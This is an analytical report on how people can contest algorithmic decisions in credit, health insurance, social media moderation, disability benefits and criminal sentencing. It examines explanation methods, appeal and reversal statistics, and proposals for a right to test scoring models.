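Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how averaging a factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could change can hide the factor that matters most to the applicant. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5 on their own. In half of the possible orders, credit use changes after credit history and adds the full 4. In the other half, it changes first and adds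 nothing. Credit use and credit history therefore each average 2, which ranks them below the other two factors.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Suppose the lender would approve her if her score fell by 3.5. Removing the missed payments wouldn't be enough, but lowering her credit use would be, because it would cancel the whole joint penalty. If the lender has the wrong figure for her credit use, the error alone caused the refusal, and the notice gives her no reason to check it.

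Ranking factors by the last column would fix this case but fail in others. Suppose a model adds a penalty of 4 if either of two things is wrong, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each appears to have no effect. The Shapley method would assign 2 to each, which seems closer to the truth.

Tests of which explanation is most faithful to the model also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two common ones. The first keeps only the factors the explanation names and checks whether they are enough to produce the result. The second removes those factors and checks whether the result changes. Suppose the model with the either-or penalty also has a third factor that adds 1 point by itself. The first test favours naming one of the two penalty factors, which alone produces 4 of the 5 points. The second favours naming the third factor, because removing it lowers the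 score by 1, while removing one penalty factor leaves the score unchanged.

The lender also has to choose an approved profile for the comparison, the same problem that arises with scorecards. Nair and colleagues allow several choices, but their illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone who only just qualifies, since the notice is meant to show where the applicant fell short of approval. That comparison seems right for an applicant who wants to qualify next time. Shanklin and colleagues don't think the law or the purpose of the notice settles how to divide a joint effect among the factors.

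When one factor dominates a refusal, most methods for identifying the reasons will probably find it. But in close cases, or when factors interact strongly, a lender can choose among several defensible lists of reasons, and the applicant can't tell that the lender had a choice.

### Telling people what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "we would have approved you if you had been using less than 40% of your credit limits". The EU's highest court has suggested that this kind of explanation may be enough in Europe. It also handles both of the difficult cases above. If two factors trigger the penalty only together, the explanation can include either one, but if either factor is enough alone, it has to include both.

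It is also more exact than a list of principal reasons, but the lender still chooses which explanation to give. In the example where the score had to fall by 3.5, any of three changes would have been enough: lowering credit use, having a longer credit history, or removing both the missed payments and the recent applications. All three explanations are true, but only some are useful to an applicant who wants a loan this year.

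*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) criticises both approaches for revealing only a few selected factors. It argues that they rely on assumptions that are often false. One is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise her income also resets her time in the job, which may lower her score. Another is that the lender can compare changes of different kinds. To choose the "smallest" change, it has to decide whether $5,000 more income is a bigger step than two more years at the same address, and the answer depends on the person.

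They also point out that what people do to get a loan affects other parts of their lives. Moving in with relatives might free up money for debts but make it harder to get to work. The model also has to stay the same long enough for the advice to work. If the lender replaces it six months later, an applicant who did everything asked of her could be refused again.

Lenders could give better advice if they knew more about applicants' lives, but applicants might not want to tell them. Lenders could also reveal more of the model, though they usually want to keep it private. Because lenders choose which factors to mention, they have power over what applicants do next. They could also hide an embarrassing reason behind a harmless one, which would defeat the 1976 aim of discouraging discrimination.

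Much of this criticism applies to advice for the next application. To contest a past denial, an applicant mainly needs the figure the lender used. If the notice said she was using 85% of her credit limits, for example, she could check that against her card statements. The lender could add the recorded value to each reason without solving any of the problems with Shapley values.

### Federal guidance on AI refusals

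The CFPB issued two documents on how these rules apply to AI, and withdrew both in 2025. The first, from May 2022, stated that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing someone however complex its model is, and that being unable to work out those reasons is no excuse.

The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with lenders that tick the closest reason on the government's sample form. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, the CFPB warned, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that people in that profession earn less. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to be more specific than "purchasing history". The CFPB argued that precise reasons are especially important with AI because applicants may not expect the model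 to use such data, and the lender doesn't have to explain how the data affected the decision.

On 12 May 2025 the agency withdrew these two circulars along with 65 other documents. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), its acting head, Russell Vought, said the agency would now issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. He also cited plans to do less enforcement. He did not argue that the AI circulars had misread the law, and he said some of the documents might be reissued. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026, and Shanklin and colleagues described them the same way in November.

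The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, points out in an article for lawyers that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation did not change, so the underlying duties remain. The regulation still forbids ticking the closest reason on the form when it isn't the real one. The agency's view of particular cases, such as the profession example, is gone, and so is its apparent willingness to act on that view. Courts can still find the reasoning persuasive, but they were never bound by it.

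A later change to the same regulation, in force since July 2026, removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns notices. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and a duty to give honest reasons is best suited to discouraging that kind.

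In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave bank examiners a new framework for AI. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is named after the federal government's new term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements and leaves banks' existing legal duties unchanged, but acknowledges that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain.

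The campaign group Better Markets objected that the OCC's framework does not address the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Lenders already have to give reasons, so a new guarantee would add little unless it required more detail or somebody enforced it.

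### What happens after people read them

Arthur Andersen's 1992 study followed people from a refusal to a correction, though it is a poor guide to accuracy. Of every 10,000 people refused credit, about 800 asked for their report and 24 got the decision reversed. In the FTC's 2012 study, about 5% of participants had an error serious enough to put them in a worse risk band. If the rate were the same among people refused credit, around 500 of the 10,000 would have had such an error.

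The comparison is rough because moving up a band doesn't always turn a refusal into an approval, and people refused credit may have more errors than average. Many of the 9,200 who didn't ask may also have known why the lender refused them. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most people with a costly error never found it. The figure might be higher today, since notices now include the credit score and its key factors, and people can get their reports online.

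*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a larger and more rigorous study, a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. A randomly chosen group received messages telling them they could view their FICO scores. These borrowers were late with payments less often than the control group, and their scores rose slightly. In a follow-up survey of some borrowers, those who had received the messages were also less likely to overestimate their scores.

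The experiment supports the Senate's hope that information about credit can educate people. But the messages to borrowers came repeatedly and did not follow a loan refusal, whereas an adverse action notice comes once, with bad news. Paying on time is also different from finding a mistake. Knowing their scores more accurately might even make people less likely to suspect an error, which is helpful only if the scores are right.

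People who have been turned down seem to want advice as well as reasons. In *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022), 133 people chose the information they would most like from an employer. The most popular choice was how their profile would need to change to improve their chances (39%), followed by the main factors the employer used to distinguish between applicants (26%) and the characteristics of the successful ones (24%). Job seekers may expect to apply for similar posts again soon, so borrowers might answer differently, particularly if they suspected a mistake.

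More explanation doesn't necessarily help people spot errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its answer, while others saw only the answer. When the model made a large mistake, those who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much to take in. However, the participants had no special knowledge of the apartments. A borrower has a much easier task checking her own card balance if the lender shows her the balance it used.

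An explanation can also make a process seem fairer without making it more accurate. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people different versions of an imaginary loan decision. Explanations improved their opinion of the information they received, and a chance to contest the decision improved their opinion of the procedure. The study did not test whether participants could tell a wrong decision from a right one. A lender that judged its letters by customer satisfaction might therefore choose a reassuring letter over one that helped people find mistakes.

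In 2020 the CFPB invited teams from the financial industry to design better electronic notices. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, the teams suggested chatbots, customised videos and advice on how to get approved next time. The event produced no evidence about which of these ideas work.

Lenders could test fairly cheaply whether more detailed notices help applicants contest refusals, because they already send notices. A lender could randomly give some refused applicants the usual list of factors and others the same list with the recorded figures added, then count how many in each group found an error, got it corrected and had the decision changed.

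## How many people appeal, and how many win, outside credit?

Most people who get an adverse decision never appeal, even where those who do usually win. In 2024, patients and their doctors appealed about one in nine refusals by private Medicare insurers and won four-fifths of those appeals. People with individual health plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed about one refusal in 320. Social media users in the EU file tens of millions of complaints a year. Very few take a failed complaint to an outside body, and Meta has ignored most of the decisions one such body made against it.

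### Appeals times wins

An appeal corrects a mistake only if the person affected files one and then wins. If a is the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, and w is the share of those people who win, then

share of mistakes corrected = a × w.

Suppose a system wrongly flags 10,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win. Then 500 people appeal, 400 win, and 9,600 remain wrongly flagged. Deciding every appeal correctly would clear 100 more people, while doubling the appeal rate at the same 80% success rate would clear 400 more.

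Organisations can't normally report a, the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, because they would have to know which of their decisions were wrong. Instead, they report the share of all refused people who appeal, which may be quite different.

### Health insurers

American health insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. The most complete figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government-run Medicare programme for older and disabled people. A patient or doctor first appeals a refusal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds the refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

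The newest figures, for 2025, are in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. Insurers only had to publish percentages, so the figures don't show how many people appealed.

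KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, about 470,000. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those, about 380,000, which is about 9% of all refusals. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. The drop from 80.7% to 67% in 2025 doesn't show that insurers became stricter, because the later figure covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers and is weighted by enrolment.

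Reversal rates varied widely among insurers in 2024: Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser reversed 51%. A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, since the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. Still, most people refused by Centene did not appeal, though almost all of them would have been wise to do so.

Marketplace patients appeal less often and win less often. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment that patients had already received. Insurers refused about 85 million of the 451 million claims from providers in their networks, and people appealed at least 262,982 of those refusals. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed refusals, but its raw counts give 63%. By those counts, insurers reversed about 97,000 refusals, roughly one in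 900. A patient who loses may be able to ask an outside reviewer to decide, and at least 5,881 appeals went that far.

Many of these refusals probably mattered less to patients than a refusal to authorise surgery would. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. A provider can also file a new claim instead of appealing. If the insurer pays the new claim, the old one still counts as a refusal, so the one-in-900 figure understates how often insurers eventually pay.

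None of these counts separates refusals made with algorithms from the rest. KFF thinks AI and electronic systems partly explain why the median decision on a non-urgent request took only about a day in 2025. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI. These reports would help researchers find out whether patients win more often when they appeal refusals made with algorithms than when they appeal those made by human reviewers.

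### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

If insurers reverse 80% of the refusals that people appeal, the share of all refusals that are wrong could still be much lower. Suppose insurers A and B each refuse 10,000 requests, receive 500 appeals and reverse 400 refusals. Insurer A made 400 mistakes, and every patient affected appealed. Insurer B made 8,000 mistakes, and its patients appealed 5% of the time whether or not they had a good case. The two companies would publish identical figures, even though 7,600 of B's mistakes were never corrected.

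To tell them apart, someone has to check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for Medicare Advantage in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Experts reviewed 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and the inspector general estimated from these that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

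In the same year, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 130 were wrong, 75 were appealed and a little over 60 were reversed. Treating the reversal rate as the error rate would overstate the number of wrong refusals about sixfold.

The same figures suggest that wrongly refused patients were much more likely than others to appeal. If every reversal corrected one of the 130 mistakes, nearly half of the wrongly refused patients appealed and won, while fewer than 2% of the others appealed. Even then, about half of the wrong refusals stood. The real difference in appeal rates was presumably smaller, because some reversals must have followed from new documents. The estimate is also rough because it comes from 250 cases in a single week. But it shows that a low overall appeal rate can hide a much higher rate among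 people with a good case.

### Complaints to social media platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user can complain to a platform that removes her post, suspends her account or refuses to remove something she reported, and the platform must review its decision. If she is still dissatisfied, she can go to court or take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. That body can't force the platform to comply.

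Software makes most of the original decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the official reports that large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and at least partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 30% for 165 million complaints over a longer period.

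Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to "a self-graded error rate", but it has the same weakness as the insurers' figures. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users complained about, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, receive more weak complaints or be more reluctant to reverse its decisions, and the reversal rate alone doesn't show which.

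Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) is more useful because it also includes the number of original decisions. The table compares its figures with those for health insurance. The Facebook percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned decisions from earlier periods.

| | Adverse decisions | Appeals | Reversals | Share of adverse decisions reversed | Who decides |
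|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million refusals | 470,000 (11.5%) | 380,000 (81% of appeals) | 9% | Insurer, then automatic independent review |
| Marketplace health plans, 2024 | 85 million refused claims | 263,000 (0.3%) | 97,000 (37%) | 0.1% | Insurer, then outside review on request |
| Facebook posts in the EU, first half of 2025 | 23.8 million removals | 2.25 million (9.5%) | 786,000 (35%) | 3.3% | Meta, then an outside body on request |
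| Facebook accounts in the EU, first half of 2025 | 108.7 million closures | 3.8 million (3.5%) | 862,000 (23%) | 0.8% | Meta, then an outside body on request |

Success depended heavily on the rule Meta had applied. It restored posts after 55% of complaints about removals for nudity, but only 12% of complaints about removals for hateful conduct. The low percentages for accounts are less alarming than they look, because almost 98% of the closures were for "account integrity", which probably means that most of the accounts were fake.

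Multiplying appeals by wins also leaves out any benefit to people who didn't appeal. Meta keeps a list of posts it has found to break its rules, and its software removes close copies. If an unusual number of users win appeals over copies of the same post, Meta may check whether that post belongs on the list. Removing a mistaken entry would stop the software from repeating the error. An insurer could similarly review a coverage rule when patients keep winning appeals against it.

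### Outside bodies and empty victories

Few users go beyond the platform's own review. By Maynard's count, outside bodies received 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. These bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided.

Many of those wins were probably by default. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About half were eligible, and it made some 10,300 decisions. In 72% of these, the platform didn't provide the content within 30 days, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. In the nearly 3,000 cases where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the default rulings, users won 88% of decisions, close to Maynard's figure.

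Platforms forfeit most often when users try to recover an account. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied the content it needed to review in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those. In most of the other cases, the user can expect at best a default ruling, which does not judge whether she broke the rules and which the platform can ignore.

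*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares five dispute bodies. One of them, User Rights in Berlin, employs two of the paper's authors. User Rights measured how often platforms ended up treating the content as it had recommended. TikTok did so in nearly 90% of cases and Meta's platforms in about 13%. The share of users who got the result they wanted was 69% at TikTok and under 7% at Meta.

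When decisions aren't binding, the share of mistakes corrected is therefore a × w × c, where c is the share of successful appeals that the organisation acts on. In the example with 10,000 wrongly flagged people, an organisation that acted on 13% of the 400 successful appeals would correct 52 mistakes.

Some platforms concede before the outside body has to rule. User Rights begins by sending the user's explanation to the platform, which can then change its decision. Eder and colleagues report that this step settled 35.8% of its completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

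### Disability benefits in Britain

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit that helps people with the extra costs of a disability. Claimants who disagree with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it. They can then appeal to an independent tribunal, whose decision the department must follow.

According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*, 34% of reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal. Tribunals overturned 3% of all initial decisions at a hearing, a figure that is small partly because the total includes decisions that gave claimants what they wanted. In one recent quarter, claimants lodged 22,394 PIP appeals, and the success rate was 64%, according to Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*.

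The department conceded before the hearing in 19% of appeals against initial decisions and 45% of appeals against its reviews of existing awards. By then it had already reconsidered each decision once. Some claimants may have sent new evidence, but officials probably also looked more carefully at a case once a tribunal was going to see it. Credit bureaus similarly granted more complaints when a federal regulator was watching.

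### What gets more people to appeal

Automatic review has the clearest effect because patients don't have to request it. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer. Marketplace patients have to ask for outside review, and only about 4% of those who lost their first appeal did so, according to KFF.

Automatic review may also change how insurers handle the first appeal. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers check their refusals more carefully because they know an outsider will see the ones they uphold. KFF says this may be why they reverse more refusals than marketplace insurers do. However, the two groups of patients differ in age and in the treatments they need, so the comparison can't prove that automatic review is the cause.

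Many people don't know their appeal rights. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The share was 34% among people with marketplace plans and 58% among those with Medicare. Medicare Advantage patients also appeal more often, but this may have more to do with their doctors, who can appeal for them and may have staff to do it.

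Platforms must tell users about the outside bodies, but Appeals Centre Europe complains that they do so poorly. It received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest between September 2025 and March 2026. A platform's own complaint system can also be an obstacle. The Commission has preliminarily found that how Meta lets users challenge moderation decisions breaches the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

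Help from organisations can lead to large numbers of appeals. The Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Between those months it began accepting disputes about Instagram and about account suspensions, but it credits user groups for the record number in March. The non-profit Vigilia Tech filed hundreds of disputes over racist comments on Instagram about a single football match. These groups mostly want platforms to remove other people's posts, so individuals contesting a penalty may not have the same success.

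The best evidence for simpler forms comes from the two American studies of credit report errors. People were more likely to go through with a dispute when researchers had written the letter for them. The studies recruited different people, so the letters may not explain the whole difference.

Making appeals easier also brings in more bad ones, and platforms may suspend users who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. According to Maynard, they did so about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for more than 1.5 million. Suspensions may protect reviewers' time, but they could deter someone who has lost one complaint from filing a better one.

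Medicare Advantage's automatic review doesn't help patients who never appeal, and 88.5% of refusals in 2024 were not appealed. Independent reviewers could look at all 4.1 million refusals, but that would be nearly nine times as many cases as insurers now reconsider. If 13% of refusals were still wrong, as in the 2019 sample, reviewers who caught every mistake would reverse about 530,000. That reversal rate would be far below the current 81%, but the reviewers would correct more mistakes than appeals do now.

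## What does a person need to show that a score is wrong?

A person can usually prove that a file contains a false fact with one good document. Proving a prediction wrong is much harder, because most of the evidence is in other people's records or inside the system. In Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, challengers who obtained some evidence about the system nearly always won, and those who obtained none nearly always lost, but the way Stewart chose and classified the cases exaggerates the difference.

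### Five ways to fail

Stewart identifies five points at which a challenge can fail.

| Failure | Example | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | An employer rejects an applicant without explanation | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | A lender blames "insufficient credit history" but doesn't show the history it used | Access to the evidence |
| Evidence without a forum | A platform tells a user what it removed and when, but accepts no appeals | A compulsory appeal process |
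| Forum without standards | An appeals desk can accept or reject any objection it likes | Published criteria and past decisions |
| Success without a remedy | A credit bureau admits a mistake but leaves the record unchanged | Compulsory correction |

Stewart judged access to evidence to be the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases. It may be the main obstacle less often outside court, since people who never learn why they were refused have little basis for suing.

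### What the 168 cases show

The cases date from 2012 to 2025 and cover jobs, housing, credit, health care, benefits, policing and online platforms. Stewart counted a case as a success if it ended in a judgment for the challenger, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000. By that measure, challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had some evidence about the system, but only one of the 11 in which they had none. In that one case, after a public outcry, California reinstated benefit claimants it had locked out on suspicion of fraud. Another 48 cases were still going on.

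More detailed reasons made no visible difference to whether challengers won. Those with evidence won more than 90% of the time, whether the organisation had given them detailed reasons, vague reasons or none. All four who had detailed reasons but no evidence lost, though four cases are too few to prove much.

Stewart acknowledges several limits. One person classified every case. When Stewart reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, the verdict on access was the same in 47, but a second person might have disagreed more often. The survey also leaves out disputes that never reached a court or regulator, and lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove. Strong cases may also be more likely both to produce evidence and to succeed, without the evidence causing the success.

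Stewart's method has further problems. Some of the cases came from regulators' published enforcement actions that had ended in formal findings, consent decrees or large settlements. These counted as wins by definition, and regulators usually obtain evidence when they investigate. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if their claims stayed general, so a case could be recorded as having no access because it was weak.

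That group is also small and mixed. It has 11 resolved cases in one of Stewart's tables, 13 in another and 14 in the full list. Three of the losses, against Uber and Lyft, were decided on arbitration agreements, so seeing the algorithm would not have helped. Some of the wins did not involve scores, including a settlement with the delivery company Grubhub over hidden fees.

The survey therefore can't show how much an ordinary applicant's chances would improve with evidence. The case for access rests more on Stewart's other argument, that people should lose because their evidence is weak and not because they couldn't get any.

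### Loomis could see his score but not test it

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge cited these ratings, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, when ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five years of supervision.

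Eric Loomis's COMPAS risk report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). He could check these, but the developer, Northpointe, kept secret how COMPAS weighed them. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this secrecy did not violate his right to due process. He had the same report as the sentencing judge and could argue that other facts showed the scores were inaccurate. But the court forbade judges to treat a score as the deciding factor and required written warnings about the tool's limits.

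Other facts might have shown that Loomis was safer than most people with his record, but they could not have shown that COMPAS gave his arrests too much weight or compared him with the wrong population.

Stewart puts Loomis in the group without access, but Loomis had his scores and many of the inputs, which seems to meet the survey's own definition of partial access. Stewart also reports that the court called the secrecy of COMPAS "a significant problem". But the phrase comes from a separate opinion by Justice Abrahamson and describes the court's poor understanding of the tool, as the Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017) shows.

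### Running the system again

Stewart proposes a right to test the system without suing anyone. It would work like this:

1. After an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part, the person has 30 days to ask for testing.
2. The organisation gives her access to a test copy of the version that assessed her. If it has not kept that version, the reviewer presumes in her favour.
3. She changes her details up to 50 times. Each time she sees the new score, its margin of uncertainty and her rank among applicants, but not the model's workings or anyone else's data.
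4. She can appeal if a change that shouldn't matter reverses the result or moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points. Smaller shifts count if she was close to the cut-off, as do several changes that point to the same kind of discrimination.
5. The organisation must justify the difference to an independent adjudicator.

Here the applicant, not the organisation, chooses which factors to examine. Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 for a job that requires 0.60. Her score rises to 0.71 if she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, to 0.58 if she changes her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon, and to 0.69 if she replaces the older programming tools on her résumé with newer ones.

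The name change is the clearest evidence of unfairness because a name has no bearing on engineering, though it would not have got her past the cut-off. The newer tools are weaker evidence, because the employer could reasonably reply that knowing them is a real qualification. The graduation year suggests age bias, but the altered résumé describes someone who graduated in 2011 and has 25 years' experience, and a model may react oddly to such an unusual combination.

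Someone who runs many tests is also likely to find a large shift by chance. Stewart estimates that about 8% of changes would trigger a review even if the threshold were 20 points. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one trigger would be more than half with ten tests and 98% with 50 (1 − 0.92⁵⁰). Nearly everyone could then appeal, including people the system had treated well. Requiring applicants to name the factors they suspect before they start testing would help.

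The answers also reveal part of how the model works. An applicant who tests small changes to her income can find the level at which the lender would approve her, and a group that pools its tests can learn much more. Huang and Grote, who propose a similar right, warn that outsiders might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. For this reason they accept a limit on the number of tests, although a limit makes errors harder to find.

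Stewart argues that 50 tests are far too few to map a system with dozens of inputs, and that companies could watch for groups submitting identical tests. Stewart also points out that American campaigners have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 to detect discrimination, without the widespread gaming critics might have feared. But a landlord doesn't give each visitor a precise score, so the precedent is only mildly reassuring. Stewart's safeguards also conflict, because one limits each person to ten tests a month, which would stop anyone from using all 50 in time.

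Fifty tests may be too few to find discrimination that depends on a combination of traits. In Huang and Grote's example, an applicant would still fail if she were a white woman or a man of her own race, but would pass if she were a white man. Testing every combination of n traits takes 2ⁿ − 1 tests, which is 31 for five traits and 63 for six. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the system to help people choose what to test.

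Companies could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system. Stewart proposes that regulators run surprise tests and penalise any difference. Stewart expects the costs to be modest because few people would use the right, and cites about eight million credit disputes a year. That figure looks too low, since Experian alone handles more than a million a month.

Testing COMPAS with different inputs might not have helped Loomis contest his score. If he had entered half as many arrests and the score had fallen, he would have shown only that arrests raise the score. If he had entered his sex as female and the score had fallen, he would have shown that men get higher scores. But the court already knew that COMPAS considers gender, and accepted this because it makes the predictions more accurate.

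### Can anyone refute a probability?

Testing is most useful to someone who has already found an error in their data. Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her, can enter the right one into the model and see whether the bank would have approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a bank can hardly reject this evidence without questioning its own model.

If the facts about a person are right, an explanation of the model rarely proves the decision wrong. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a seemingly absurd result can reveal a mistake about a similar applicant, but the model may still be right about her.

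One suggested test is to check whether equally good models agree. A lender could train 100 models on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point. Suppose 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 models are wrong, so a lender that picks one at random has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong.

This is a good reason to review her case, because the result depended partly on luck. But it doesn't mean her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the mistaken models are the 30 that would have approved her, and the lender didn't use one of those. Even if all 100 models had refused her, the refusal could still be wrong, because they could all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

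More fundamentally, a score can be hard to prove wrong because one person may not have a single correct probability. Suppose a lender gives a self-employed nurse a 25% risk of default, based on other self-employed people. Another lender compares her with other nurses and gets 10%. Both figures can be accurate for their groups. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) notes that valid medical models often give the same patient very different risks for this reason. *On Individual Risk* (2014) surveys several attempts to define a person's true risk and finds problems with all of them.

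The applicant's own behaviour would not prove the score wrong either. If she got a loan elsewhere and repaid it, the first lender could answer that it had expected three out of four such people to repay.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that outcomes across a group can show more than one person's outcome. Suppose the lender gives 200 self-employed nurses a 25% risk each, and only 20 default. If the scores were right, about 50 would default, and chance would rarely move that total by more than 12. The model therefore overestimates the risk for self-employed nurses as a group, and a nurse in that group has a strong case for a new score.

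She would struggle to assemble this evidence herself because she would need other people's records. She would also have to choose the group before looking at the results, because anyone who searches through enough groups will find one that did unusually well. If the lender refused all 200, nobody knows how many would have repaid. The lender could find out by approving a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, though that would cost it money. For Loomis, the equivalent evidence would have been a study of how well COMPAS predicted reoffending in Wisconsin, which no one had completed.

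*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that people can simply choose a method that should give accurate predictions for the groups they care about. This seems right, but in a dispute the lender chooses the method, and the applicant may care about a different group.

An individual will usually do better by supplying a fact that the system ignored. In *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*, Metikoš notes that developers decide which facts about a person matter, and their choices may not suit everyone. The hospital's model, for example, did not consider Yaojun's blood disorder. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces her early drafts. They prove that using more information does not increase mistakes on average, and may reduce them, provided the decision maker interprets it as well as possible.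 But the school's software cannot process the drafts, so a person has to judge how much weight to give them.

### Do reviewers overrule the right scores?

Several of the laws described earlier provide for human review. This helps only if reviewers are more likely to reverse wrong decisions than right ones. Researchers seem to have run few experiments on appeals themselves, but they have studied people who make decisions after seeing a score or a computer's answer.

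*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well untrained people catch the mistakes of face recognition software. At the strictest setting, they caught about 80% of the false matches. But their sensitivity, a measure of how well they could tell false matches from true ones, was only about 1, where 0 means guessing. By the standard formula, they would also have rejected about 44% of the true matches.

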